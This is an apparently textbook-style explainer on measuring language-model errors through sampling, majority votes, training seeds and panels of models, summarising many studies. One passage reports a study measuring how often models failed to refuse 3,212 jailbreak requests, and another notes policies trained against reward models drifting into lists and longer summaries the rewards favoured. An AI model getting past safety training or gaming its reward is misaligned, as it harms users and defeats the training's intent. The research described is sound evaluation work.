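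A small selection gives only a rough estimate. If 50 labelled questions reach 80 percent agreement and the majority answer is wrong on five of them, the estimated error rate at that level is 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 percent. An unrepresentative selection adds to the uncertainty. On the 47 questions that Bahuguna explored first, Qwen's single-sample accuracy was 41.8 percent, compared with 34.2 percent on the whole test.

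The labels may also be wrong. Ding found a few GPQA questions whose answer key looked doubtful, including one where the models consistently gave a different answer. Even perfect labels give only the rate of confident errors. They don't identify which unlabelled answers are wrong, and the rate may change when users ask different kinds of questions.

The same labelled questions can show whether more samples help. The user stores many samples for each question, repeatedly draws smaller groups of different sizes from them, and plots how often the majority vote is correct at each size. If three of eight stored samples are right and five give the same wrong answer, one sample is right 37.5 percent of the time and a vote over three is right 28.6 percent of the time. A line that falls as the groups grow points to a systematic error, and a rising line points to chance errors. Averaging across questions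 can hide the falling lines, so it helps to plot each question separately.

The last point on such a line is always 0 or 100 percent unless there is a tie, however close the real probabilities are, because only one group of eight can be drawn from eight samples. A model that is right half the time has a 36 percent chance of producing three or fewer correct samples out of eight. Close questions therefore need more samples before the user can call the error systematic. A line that stays at zero may instead mean that the correct answer never appeared.

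### Checks that work without them

On multiple-choice questions, the user can shuffle the options into several random orders, take a majority vote for each order, and match the letters back to their options. If the majority answer differs between orders, at least one of those answers is wrong. Adding up the votes for each option across all the orders also reduces the influence of position.

Ding reordered the answer options on 48 GPQA questions and took 50 samples for the original order and for each of two new ones. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority option in all three orders on only 35 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56 percent. Both models chose D about 15 or 16 percent of the time, whichever option was listed there, compared with the 25 percent expected if they chose each letter equally often. Much of the agreement between samples in the original order was therefore due to the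 position of the option they chose.

Accuracy dropped from 50 to 29 percent for mini and from 46 to 39 percent for GPT-4.1, but the drops are uncertain because there were so few questions. Avoiding D doesn't obviously explain them, because the correct answers were evenly spread over the four letters to begin with. If the drops are real, the models may have partly remembered the published order of the answers.

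Shuffling the answer options can't reveal a mistake about the subject itself, because a model that misunderstands the chemistry will pick the same wrong option wherever that option appears in the list.

Rewording the question can catch a few more errors. The bicycle question could give the second stop as "15 miles before reaching the finish", and a model that had answered 40 might now subtract 15 from 60. If the majority answer changes, at least one of the two votes was wrong, as long as both versions ask the same thing. Somebody has to check that they do, and that the new wording doesn't give away a step of the solution.

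Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how much such checks miss. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions varied in ten ways, including reordered options, paraphrases, translations and added irrelevant text. Each check compared the answer to the original question with the answers to three variants and scored their consistency from 0 to 1.

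In their counts, the original answer was wrong about 34 percent of the time when consistency was below 0.8, compared with about 6 percent when it was higher. But because most answers were consistent, the consistent group still contained 60 percent of all errors, and most of those were the same wrong answer in every version. Inconsistency is therefore a good reason to send a question to a person, but consistent answers should still get some checking. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the remaining errors on a small labelled set before relying on such a filter in a new field.

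When a question comes with a document, the error may be in the document. *FinVeriQA* (2026), which tests a system for financial research, replaced the figures in the source material with wrong ones. The accuracy of a five-sample vote fell from 50 percent to zero, but agreement barely changed, from 0.55 to 0.59. The samples agreed because they were all based on the same wrong number. Shuffling and rewording leave that number in place, as would giving the same document to a separately trained model. Finding the error requires checking the figure against its original source.

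## How much a new training seed changes a model's errors

Running the same training program again with a different seed is the simplest way to get a second model that might expose the first one's systematic errors. It also isolates the effect of chance during training. If two models differ only in their seed and prefer different answers to a question, chance led at least one of them to a wrong answer.

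### What a seed changes

A new pretraining seed can change the starting weights, the order of the data, and even which texts a model is trained on. If training ends before covering the whole collection, two models given the data in different orders are trained on partly different texts.

In fine-tuning, a new seed changes only the order of the examples and the starting values of any weights the developer adds. In reinforcement learning, it also changes which responses the model samples during training. Two copies may sample different solutions early on, be rewarded for them, and become less alike as training continues.

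The design of the network, the source of the text, the training method and the reward all stay the same.

Seeds can still affect average performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed, and accuracy varied more between these runs than with any change to data or recipe it tested. The share of responses that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 percent, although the language and length of the reasoning hardly changed. A vote between such models would mostly count the answers of those that finish with the requested line. The study estimates that confirming even its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version of the training.

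### Estimating error from disagreement

Suppose two models give different answers to 10 percent of the questions on a test. At least one of them is wrong on each of those questions, so their error rates add up to at least 10 percent and average at least 5 percent. This is only a minimum, because the models may also give the same wrong answer to other questions.

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. How often the two networks disagreed on new pictures nearly equaled how often each was wrong. By that rule, 10 percent disagreement means about 10 percent error, so researchers can estimate the error without labeling the pictures.

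The table gives averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| What differed between the networks | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training pictures | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training pictures | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training pictures and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Jiang and colleagues found that changing only the starting weights or the order of the training pictures made networks disagree nearly as much as changing the pictures themselves. They had expected a much smaller effect. Across their experiments, networks trained on the same pictures typically had an error rate 1 to 1.3 times their disagreement rate, so 10 percent disagreement would suggest an error of 10 to 13 percent.

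The networks still got many of the same pictures wrong. If their errors were independent, two networks that were each wrong on 33.7 percent of pictures would disagree on at least 45 percent, well above the 30.7 percent in the table.

The same two rates put limits on shared errors. Let e be the average error of two models, D the share of questions on which they disagree, and s the share on which both give the same wrong answer. A disagreement contains either one wrong answer or two, and a shared error always contains two. The total number of wrong answers per question, 2e, is therefore between D + 2s and 2D + 2s, which gives

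e − D ≤ s ≤ e − D/2

When a question has only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match. The share of questions on which both models make the same mistake, s, is therefore exactly e − D/2, where e is each model's error rate and D is the rate at which they disagree. If D equals e, the models share half of their errors. Two models that are each wrong on 10 percent of questions would then make the same mistake on 5 percent, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent. With more possible answers and D still equal to e, the models share at most half of their errors.

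### Why the rule works, and when it fails

Jiang and colleagues traced the near-equality to calibration. A large collection of networks that differ only in their training seed is calibrated if the share of them that chooses a class for a picture matches how often a class with that share is correct.

If the collection of networks is calibrated, then of the pictures that 80 percent of the networks call a cat and 20 percent call a dog, 80 percent show cats and 20 percent show dogs. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such a picture with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent. A fifth of the networks are wrong on each cat picture and four fifths are wrong on each dog picture, so the average error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32 percent. For any share q in place of 80 percent, both rates are 2q(1 − q), so the disagreement rate equals the average error over the whole test.

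If only 60 percent of those pictures showed cats, disagreement would underestimate the error. The networks would still disagree 32 percent of the time, but their error would be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 44 percent.

Calibration is a strong assumption because it requires any answer chosen by every network to be correct, which rules out errors shared by all training runs. The disagreement rate also equals the error rate only on average. On many individual pictures, the networks disagree more or less often than they are wrong, and these differences cancel out over the test set. The rule can therefore be used to estimate how many answers are wrong, but not which ones.

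The proof doesn't depend on the source of the randomness, so it also covers two samples from one language model. Ding's results for GPT-4.1 show how badly calibration can fail for such samples. When at least 80 percent of the model's samples agreed, two samples would disagree at most about 36 percent of the time. But the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases, so at least 38 percent of the samples were wrong.

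The rule also failed in some tests where Jiang and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs and tested them on cartoons or sketches. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reproduced the work and found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error is most needed. Checking the calibration on new data requires labels, which a user could use to measure the error directly.

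In *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, Johnson and Zhang (2023) compared disagreement (D) with error on three image datasets. The two were close to equal on one dataset, but their relationship was more complex on the others. For a new task, the equality is therefore only a guess until someone tests it on labelled questions, but the guaranteed minimum error of D/2 is safe to report.

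### Reward models with different seeds

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of the effects of pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds. It used reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a language model's responses. A developer can use the scores to choose among responses or as rewards in reinforcement learning. The researchers pretrained five models with different seeds at each of three sizes, up to three billion parameters, then fine-tuned each with five seeds on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

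On new examples similar to their training data, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy. At the largest model size, accuracy in judging summaries averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues then averaged the scores of reward models in groups of five. The models in some groups had different pretraining seeds, while those in other groups shared a pretraining run but had different fine-tuning seeds. They used each group to choose the best of several summaries, then had a larger reward model compare the chosen summary with an ordinary one.

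| What chose the summary | Preferred to an ordinary summary |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90% |

New pretraining seeds thus added more than twice as much as new fine-tuning seeds. The larger reward model was trained on the same human judgements as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model also preferred the summaries chosen with five pretraining seeds, but on a second task, helpful dialogue, its judgements did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group.

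Even reward models from five separate pretraining runs shared some mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue model to score well with a group of these reward models, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8 percent of the responses in the human data. A summarisation model came to write summaries twice as long as before. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The individual reward models gave high scores to the same habits, so averaging their scores didn't help. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong way on responses unlike their training data.

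Scoring open-ended text differs from answering a question with one correct answer, and these models are small by current standards. The experiment is still useful because it varied the two kinds of seed separately.

### Sharing a pretraining run

In a much larger study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues measured how closely a language model's failures follow its pretraining run. They used one-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on one of 25 text collections, with three seeds per collection. They gave every model the same safety training with each of two further seeds, making 150 models in all. They then drew 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 harmful requests written to get past safety training, and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

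For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between these failure rates across all requests and corrected it for sampling noise. A correlation of 1 would mean the two models' failures followed exactly the same pattern.

| Difference between the two models | Correlation of failure rates |
|---|---|
| Safety-training seed only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and text collection | 0.779 |

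A model's pattern of errors changed noticeably with a new pretraining seed but hardly at all with a new safety-training seed. Changing the training text along with the pretraining seed made little further difference to the pattern. These effects ranked in the same order for all 25 collections. The choice of text did affect how often models failed overall, accounting for about half of the variation in their failure rates.

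Failures that occur almost every time are the closest match to systematic errors. Of the requests that got past one model in at least 90 percent of samples, 75 percent did the same with a copy given a new safety-training seed, and 61 percent did the same with a model pretrained from scratch with a new seed.

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one model twice more with its original seed. These models had a correlation of 0.844 with the original and with each other, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on the same text. Reusing a seed doesn't reproduce a model's errors because tiny differences in how chips carry out calculations can accumulate during training. Runs that shared only their initial weights or only their data order were no more alike than runs that shared neither. Similar errors come from starting with the same trained weights.

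The study measured refusals, not correct answers, and its largest models had one billion parameters, so its figures for new seeds may not apply to mathematics or to larger models.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly errors correlated between models that judged which of two responses was better, on questions with a reference answer. Two of the judges came from the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same reinforcement learning, but used different training seeds (0 and 1). Their error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39, depending on the prompt, compared with an average of 0.24 between pairs of different models.

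Hossain and colleagues converted these correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges, using the formula that Bay and Yearick applied to samples. Adding the second seed raised that number by only 0.11.

Hossain and colleagues' correlation below 0.4 and Chang and colleagues' 0.984 measure different things, though both pairs of models shared their pretraining. Hossain and colleagues took one greedy verdict per question, so a judge that moved from 51 percent in favour of a response to 49 percent would reverse its verdict. Chang and colleagues averaged 20 samples, and a change of two points would hardly affect that average. A new fine-tuning seed probably changes many close decisions but few strong preferences. Changing the seed is therefore a poor way to look for systematic errors that a model makes in nearly every sample.

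### What combining seeds gains

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied what to do when training text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. They pretrained several small models on the same 200 million tokens with different seeds, then combined them by averaging their log-probabilities for each next token. This differs from a vote, because a token that every model ranks second can win. Combining the models brought a clear benefit, which would not have happened if changing the seed left every error in place.

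The researchers mainly measured loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the text that actually follows. They estimated that a single model, however large, could get no lower than 3.43, and that combining more and more models of 300 million parameters would bring the loss down to 3.34. Three of these models were enough to beat the single model's limit. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit, with data order helping slightly more.

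Combining models also improved accuracy on questions with one correct answer. Five models with 300 million parameters each averaged 63.0 percent together on three multiple-choice tests, compared with 58.5 percent for one of them alone. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters, close to the five models' total, scored 60.7 percent.

Kim and colleagues also started from one pretrained model, Llama 3.2 3B, and continued its pretraining on mathematical text in eight separate runs.

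| Models combined | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| 2 | 49.3% | 21.8% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 23.0% |
| 8 | 53.0% | 23.5% |

These models shared their original pretraining, yet combining eight of them added nine points on GSM8K. Each had been trained further on four billion tokens of text, repeated several times, which gave them more opportunity to diverge than a short fine-tuning run would. The gain was measured against one model answering alone, not against a vote over eight of its samples, so some of it may come from removing chance errors that self-consistency would also have removed.

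In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (November 2026) studied how such gains change as models grow. They divided a model's avoidable loss into two parts. Combining several models removes one part, whose size they call the spread. The other part remains because the models share it, so disagreement between them does not reveal it.

Both parts shrink as models grow, but the spread shrinks more slowly than the shared part. For each tenfold increase in parameters, the spread fell by 17 to 37 percent and the shared part by about 32 to 53 percent. Combining models should therefore remove a growing share of the avoidable loss, though the size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the loss that no model could avoid. In most comparisons, one larger model still did better than several smaller ones with the same total size or training compute.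 Kim and colleagues found the opposite in a setting with little text, many repetitions and carefully tuned training.

The spread was also several times larger on some specialised material, such as chess games and computer-checked proofs. New seeds may therefore reveal more errors on subjects that the training text covered poorly. But a lower loss on the next token does not guarantee a better final answer, and the study did not count how often models gave the same wrong answer.

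Developers can save money by training one model part of the way and then continuing it in several separate runs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much spread this loses compared with training every model from the start. If the models share a fraction f of their training, the loss is approximately

0.857 × f^0.445

Splitting after a tenth of the training loses about 31 percent of the spread, compared with 63 percent when splitting halfway and 82 percent with a tenth left. The fit comes from small models, so the exact figures may differ for large ones.

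LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, reduced the spread further. When the models split after 62.5 percent of training, LoRA copies had a quarter to a half as much spread as copies whose weights could all change. By the formula, that is roughly 8 to 15 percent of the spread between fully separate models.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalised models for making similar predictions, which increased the spread but made each model worse by nearly as much. Kim and colleagues had more success when they trained models for longer and weakened regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training text too closely. These changes made individual models worse but lowered the estimated limit for a large group from 3.34 to 3.27.

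### New seeds or more varied models

Someone who can only fine-tune an existing model is unlikely to correct many systematic errors by training with a few new seeds. It makes more sense to draw more samples from one copy to reduce chance errors, and to get a second answer from a model with a different pretraining run. Many such models are already available, so this usually requires no training. Extra fine-tuning runs can still be worthwhile when average performance varies widely between seeds, because a developer can test several copies on labelled questions and keep the best.

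Changing only the seed makes more sense for a developer who can pretrain several models. The models should have similar average accuracy, so weaker models are less likely to outvote a stronger one. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, new text added little variety beyond what a new pretraining run already provided. If the budget doesn't cover complete runs, the models should split from a shared run as early in training as possible.

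Varied models are more useful than models that differ only in seed when the suspected cause of error is shared by every seed, such as a false claim in the training text or a flaw in the reward. However, varied models can also differ in accuracy, and models from different developers may still make the same mistakes.

A set of labelled questions can show how much any chosen models add. The user takes each model's majority answer over many samples, so that chance errors aren't mistaken for real differences, and then measures the models' average error rate and how often they disagree. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 percent of the questions and disagree on 6 percent. By the inequality above, they give the same wrong answer on 14 to 17 percent of the questions, so comparing them would miss at least 70 percent of each model's errors.

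## Voting across separately trained models

Models that differ only in their training seed still share many systematic errors, so most experiments with panels of models use models from different developers. Whether such a panel improves on repeated sampling from one model depends on how often its members make the same mistake and how much they differ in strength.

### Running a panel

A panel needs at least three models for a majority to settle disagreements. The user should first test the candidates on a few hundred labelled questions and keep models of similar accuracy, since two weak models can outvote a strong one. It also helps to compare each pair's wrong answers. If two models give the same wrong answer nearly every time, the second adds hardly any information to the vote.

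Each model then gets the question in a separate conversation, without seeing the others' answers. Sampling one response per model uses the least compute, but taking each model's majority answer over several samples removes many chance errors before the models' answers are combined.

A program extracts and normalises the answers as it would for self-consistency. Models from different developers format their answers differently, so a parser that works for one model's answers may misread another's.

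The program returns the majority answer if enough models agree. If too few do, it can withhold the answer, call more models or pass the question to a person. The user should set the required level of agreement in advance, using the labelled questions.

### Independent work, shared mistakes

Engineers applied voting to ordinary software long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. Its promised reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

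Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, without discussing the work with each other. They ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs.

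On 1,255 inputs, however, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults were easy mistakes to make. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these cases.

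Littlewood and Rushby (2011) explain such results by differences in difficulty between inputs in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and all the failures fall among the hardest 1 percent of inputs, where each program independently fails a tenth of the time. Both fail together on one input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates predicts, but only a tenth as often as each program fails. Littlewood and Rushby therefore reject the conclusion that diversity is useless. A second program can help a great deal, but the size of the benefit can't be calculated by multiplying the two failure rates.

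### A panel that chooses among twelve answers

Ning Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared a panel of language models with self-consistency. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, produced 12 candidate answers to each question. Self-consistency chose the most common of the 12. The panel models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each solved the question once without seeing the candidates, and a program chose the candidate that matched the most of their answers. It broke ties by how often each answer appeared among the 12. Both methods chose from the same candidates, so neither had the advantage of better candidates.

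| Test | Questions | Self-consistency (%) | Panel's choice (%) | Best possible choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 65.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 33.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (random selection) | 1,000 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
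| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7 | 97.2 | 97.9 |

The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 is six questions. The panel gained five questions on GPQA-Diamond, which could be chance. OlympiadBench gives firmer evidence because it has many more questions. When Liu used DeepSeek-V3.2 to produce the candidates instead, the panel gained 4.8 points on OlympiadBench, 6.6 on GPQA-Diamond and nothing on AIME 2025.

These gains may arise because the other models make different mistakes from Qwen3-235B, or because they are better at the questions. To separate the two causes, Liu compared votes among several samples from one model with votes among different models, keeping the average accuracy of the voters the same. On AIME 2024, votes among different models were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate. On AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points. The fairest comparison thus shows a clear benefit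 only on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions.

Liu also measured error correlations. Averaged over five tests, the correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different families. The drop from one model to several is large and appears on every test. The further drop from one family to several is less certain, because on three of the five tests the models from different families had slightly more correlated errors than the Qwen models.

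The scores are surprisingly low for such strong models. When all four models answered directly and voted, they scored 43.3 percent on AIME 2025. In Komiyama and colleagues' experiment, the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B averaged 76.3 percent on the same test with one response. Some of the errors may therefore come from unfinished responses or misread answers. If those failures affected different models on different questions, they would explain part of the panel's advantage.

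### The chance of a unanimous mistake

The most dangerous result for a panel is a wrong answer from every member, because no level of agreement can expose it. Liu derived a formula for how often this happens, using three quantities that a user can measure on labelled questions:

- a, the models' average accuracy
- ρ, the average correlation between their errors
- s, the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer

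For M models, and with k = 1/ρ − 1, the chance of a unanimous wrong answer is

s^M × Π_{j=0}^{M−1} ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j)

The product is the chance that all M models are wrong, and s^M is the chance that they then all choose the same wrong answer. The formula assumes that question difficulty follows a beta distribution, with k set so that the variation in difficulty produces the measured correlation.

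Suppose three models have an average accuracy of 0.8, an error correlation of 0.5 and a shared-wrong-answer rate of 0.5. Then k is 1, and the three factors of the product are 0.2/1, 1.2/2 and 2.2/3. The first model is wrong 20 percent of the time. If it is wrong, the question is probably hard, so the second model's chance of being wrong rises to 60 percent. If both are wrong, the third is wrong 73 percent of the time. All three are therefore wrong on 8.8 percent of questions, and multiplying by 0.5³ gives a unanimous wrong answer on 1.1 percent. If the errors were independent, the figure would be 0.2³ × 0.5³, or 0.1 percent.

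Under the same model of difficulty, all three are right on 67.2 percent of questions. A unanimous answer would therefore be wrong about 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for an answer from one model. Unanimous errors are still eleven times as common as they would be if the models erred independently.

The reliability of a unanimous answer depends heavily on the number of possible answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and unanimous errors occur on the full 8.8 percent of questions. With the same accuracy and error correlation, a unanimous answer would then be wrong about 12 percent of the time.

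Across Liu's seven tests, the predicted accuracy of the panel's vote was off by 2.8 points on average, though on AIME 2025 the prediction was 53.1 percent and the result was 43.3 percent. On MMLU-Pro, the simple formula greatly overestimated unanimous errors, predicting them on 41 percent of questions when the actual rate was 14.3 percent. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so several wrong answers can be popular at once. Replacing s^M with the sum of s_j^M over the popular wrong answers lowered the prediction to 15.5 percent.

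Liu measured the formula's inputs on the same questions whose results it then predicted, so a close match was easier to achieve than it would be on new questions. Pairwise correlations can also mislead when the panel is large. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found that estimates based on these correlations underestimated how often every model fails on open-ended questions by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. With enough labelled questions, counting the whole panel's joint failures is safer.

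Some apparent shared errors are grading errors. Liu read all six unanimous errors on GPQA-Diamond and found that two were correct answers that the grading program had failed to match. In a third, the models gave an energy per mole while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram, which is arguably another grading error. Others were real mistakes. In one, all four models set up a particle accelerator problem in the same wrong way and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

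### How alike are the mistakes?

Much larger comparisons show that shared wrong answers are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on MMLU-Pro, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

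On MMLU-Pro, agreement on errors was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same basic architecture. Agreement also rose with accuracy. On the four-option questions, Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer on about 60 percent of the questions they both miss. The estimate is about 74 percent when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A user who picks the best model from each company may therefore get less variety than they expect.

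Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Comparing models' wrong answers on questions with known answers would reveal such near-duplicates before they were added to a panel.

Part of the similarity between accurate models may come from faulty questions. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option and were marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Better models make fewer real errors, so faulty questions account for a larger share of their answers that are marked wrong. But Bradley found that the key was right on most of the questions where models agreed on an answer marked wrong.

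The 60 percent figure applies only when both models are wrong, so a user also needs to know how often that happens. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models are each wrong on 20 percent of questions and their error correlation is 0.47, both are wrong on 11.5 percent of questions (0.04 + 0.47 × 0.16). If they choose the same wrong option in 60 percent of those cases, they give the same wrong answer on 6.9 percent of all questions. With independent errors and random choices among three wrong options, that figure would be 1.3 percent.

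The formula also explains why pairing models from different families may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and used small classifiers to read the judgements from the models' internal values. Choosing the second model from another family lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with a different type of classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

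Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 percent of questions, with an error correlation of 0.36. Both are wrong on 9.8 percent of questions. Replacing one with a model from another family that has a correlation of only 0.26 but is wrong 25 percent of the time reduces this to just 9.5 percent, because the extra errors cancel nearly all the benefit of the lower correlation.

Variety among models helps when accuracy stays the same. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares 200 panels chosen for variety with panels of equally capable models. The varied panels gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten tests and more correct ones on nine. Most of the reported differences were around one answer in a hundred. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the varied panels were right 83.9 percent of the time and the others 83.1 percent. The largest drop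 in wrong answers, 4.3 per hundred, came on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. On that test, the varied panels also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per hundred and left 5.5 more questions per hundred unanswered.

### Polls that did not improve accuracy

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) is much more negative about voting. The researchers asked five open models yes-or-no questions and drew 25 samples from each, for 125 votes per question. They tried a plain majority, votes weighted by the models' stated confidence, and a rule that picks whichever answer is more popular than the models predicted. None of these consistently beat a single sample. The paper attributes this to correlated errors. On 53 percent of the MATH problems that several models got wrong, those models gave the same wrong answer.

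Voting was unusually unlikely to help on these questions. One set asked about events after the models' training data ended, and single samples were right about half the time, no better than chance. Voting can't improve accuracy if no model knows anything about the answer. Another set contained 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, on which accuracy was as low as 5.7 percent. Most of those errors were systematic, so voting could only make them worse.

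The other two sets had 100 questions each, so the margin of error was around eight to ten points and the tests could easily have missed a modest gain. On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, voting over GPT-OSS-20B's own samples did raise its accuracy from 74.0 to 79.9 percent.

On the last set, which tests common sense, the same model's accuracy fell from 62.5 percent with one sample to 38.9 percent with a vote. That result is hard to believe. Even if every sample was right on the questions the vote got right, 39 percent of the samples would have to be right on the questions it got wrong. Nearly all of the votes on those questions would have to be close, yet Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that raising the temperature changed the majority answer in only 2.9 percent of cases. The two accuracy figures may have been calculated differently.

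They also tested models on questions with no correct answer, showing them random strings of 32 characters and telling them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still matched more often than chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. Models can therefore agree because they share habits in choosing letters, which is a reason to shuffle the options separately for each model on a panel.

### Does a panel beat its strongest member?

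A panel that improves on a weak model may still not be worth using, because the user could ask the panel's strongest member alone. Ma and Zhang tested this on their 150 competition problems. They started with a vote over 16 samples from one model, then drew eight responses from a second model, the helper. If enough of the eight agreed on a different answer, that answer replaced the original.

Replacing a wrong answer with a right one counts as a rescue, and replacing a right answer with a wrong one counts as a regression. With R rescues and D regressions among N questions, accuracy changes by (R − D)/N. The table shows the results when five matching responses were enough to replace an answer.

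| Original model | Helper | Original model alone (%) | With the helper (%) | Stronger of the two alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | 69.6 | 76.7 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Qwen3-30B | 69.6 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1-8B | 81.3 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-30B | 81.3 | 86.0 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-R1-8B | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 |

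Adding Qwen3-30B's eight responses raised DeepSeek-R1-8B's score by 14 points, but those eight responses would have scored 84.0 percent on their own, so the weaker model's 16 samples did not improve accuracy. Only the combination of GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B scored higher than both of its members, and that 1.8-point gain could have been due to chance.

Requiring more agreement made replacements rarer but did not reliably improve them. With a more accurate helper, rescues fell from 9.0 per hundred questions when five of the eight responses had to agree to 0.5 when all eight did. Calculating answers with programs was better at avoiding regressions. Ma and Zhang had the original model write eight programs for each question, and ran them. When six had to agree, the programs rescued 2.6 answers per hundred and caused no regressions. When five had to agree, they rescued 2.8 and caused 0.7 regressions.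 Accuracy rose by similar amounts at both thresholds, so the regressions would have been easy to miss in a single accuracy score.

A vote among many models can still be less accurate than the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

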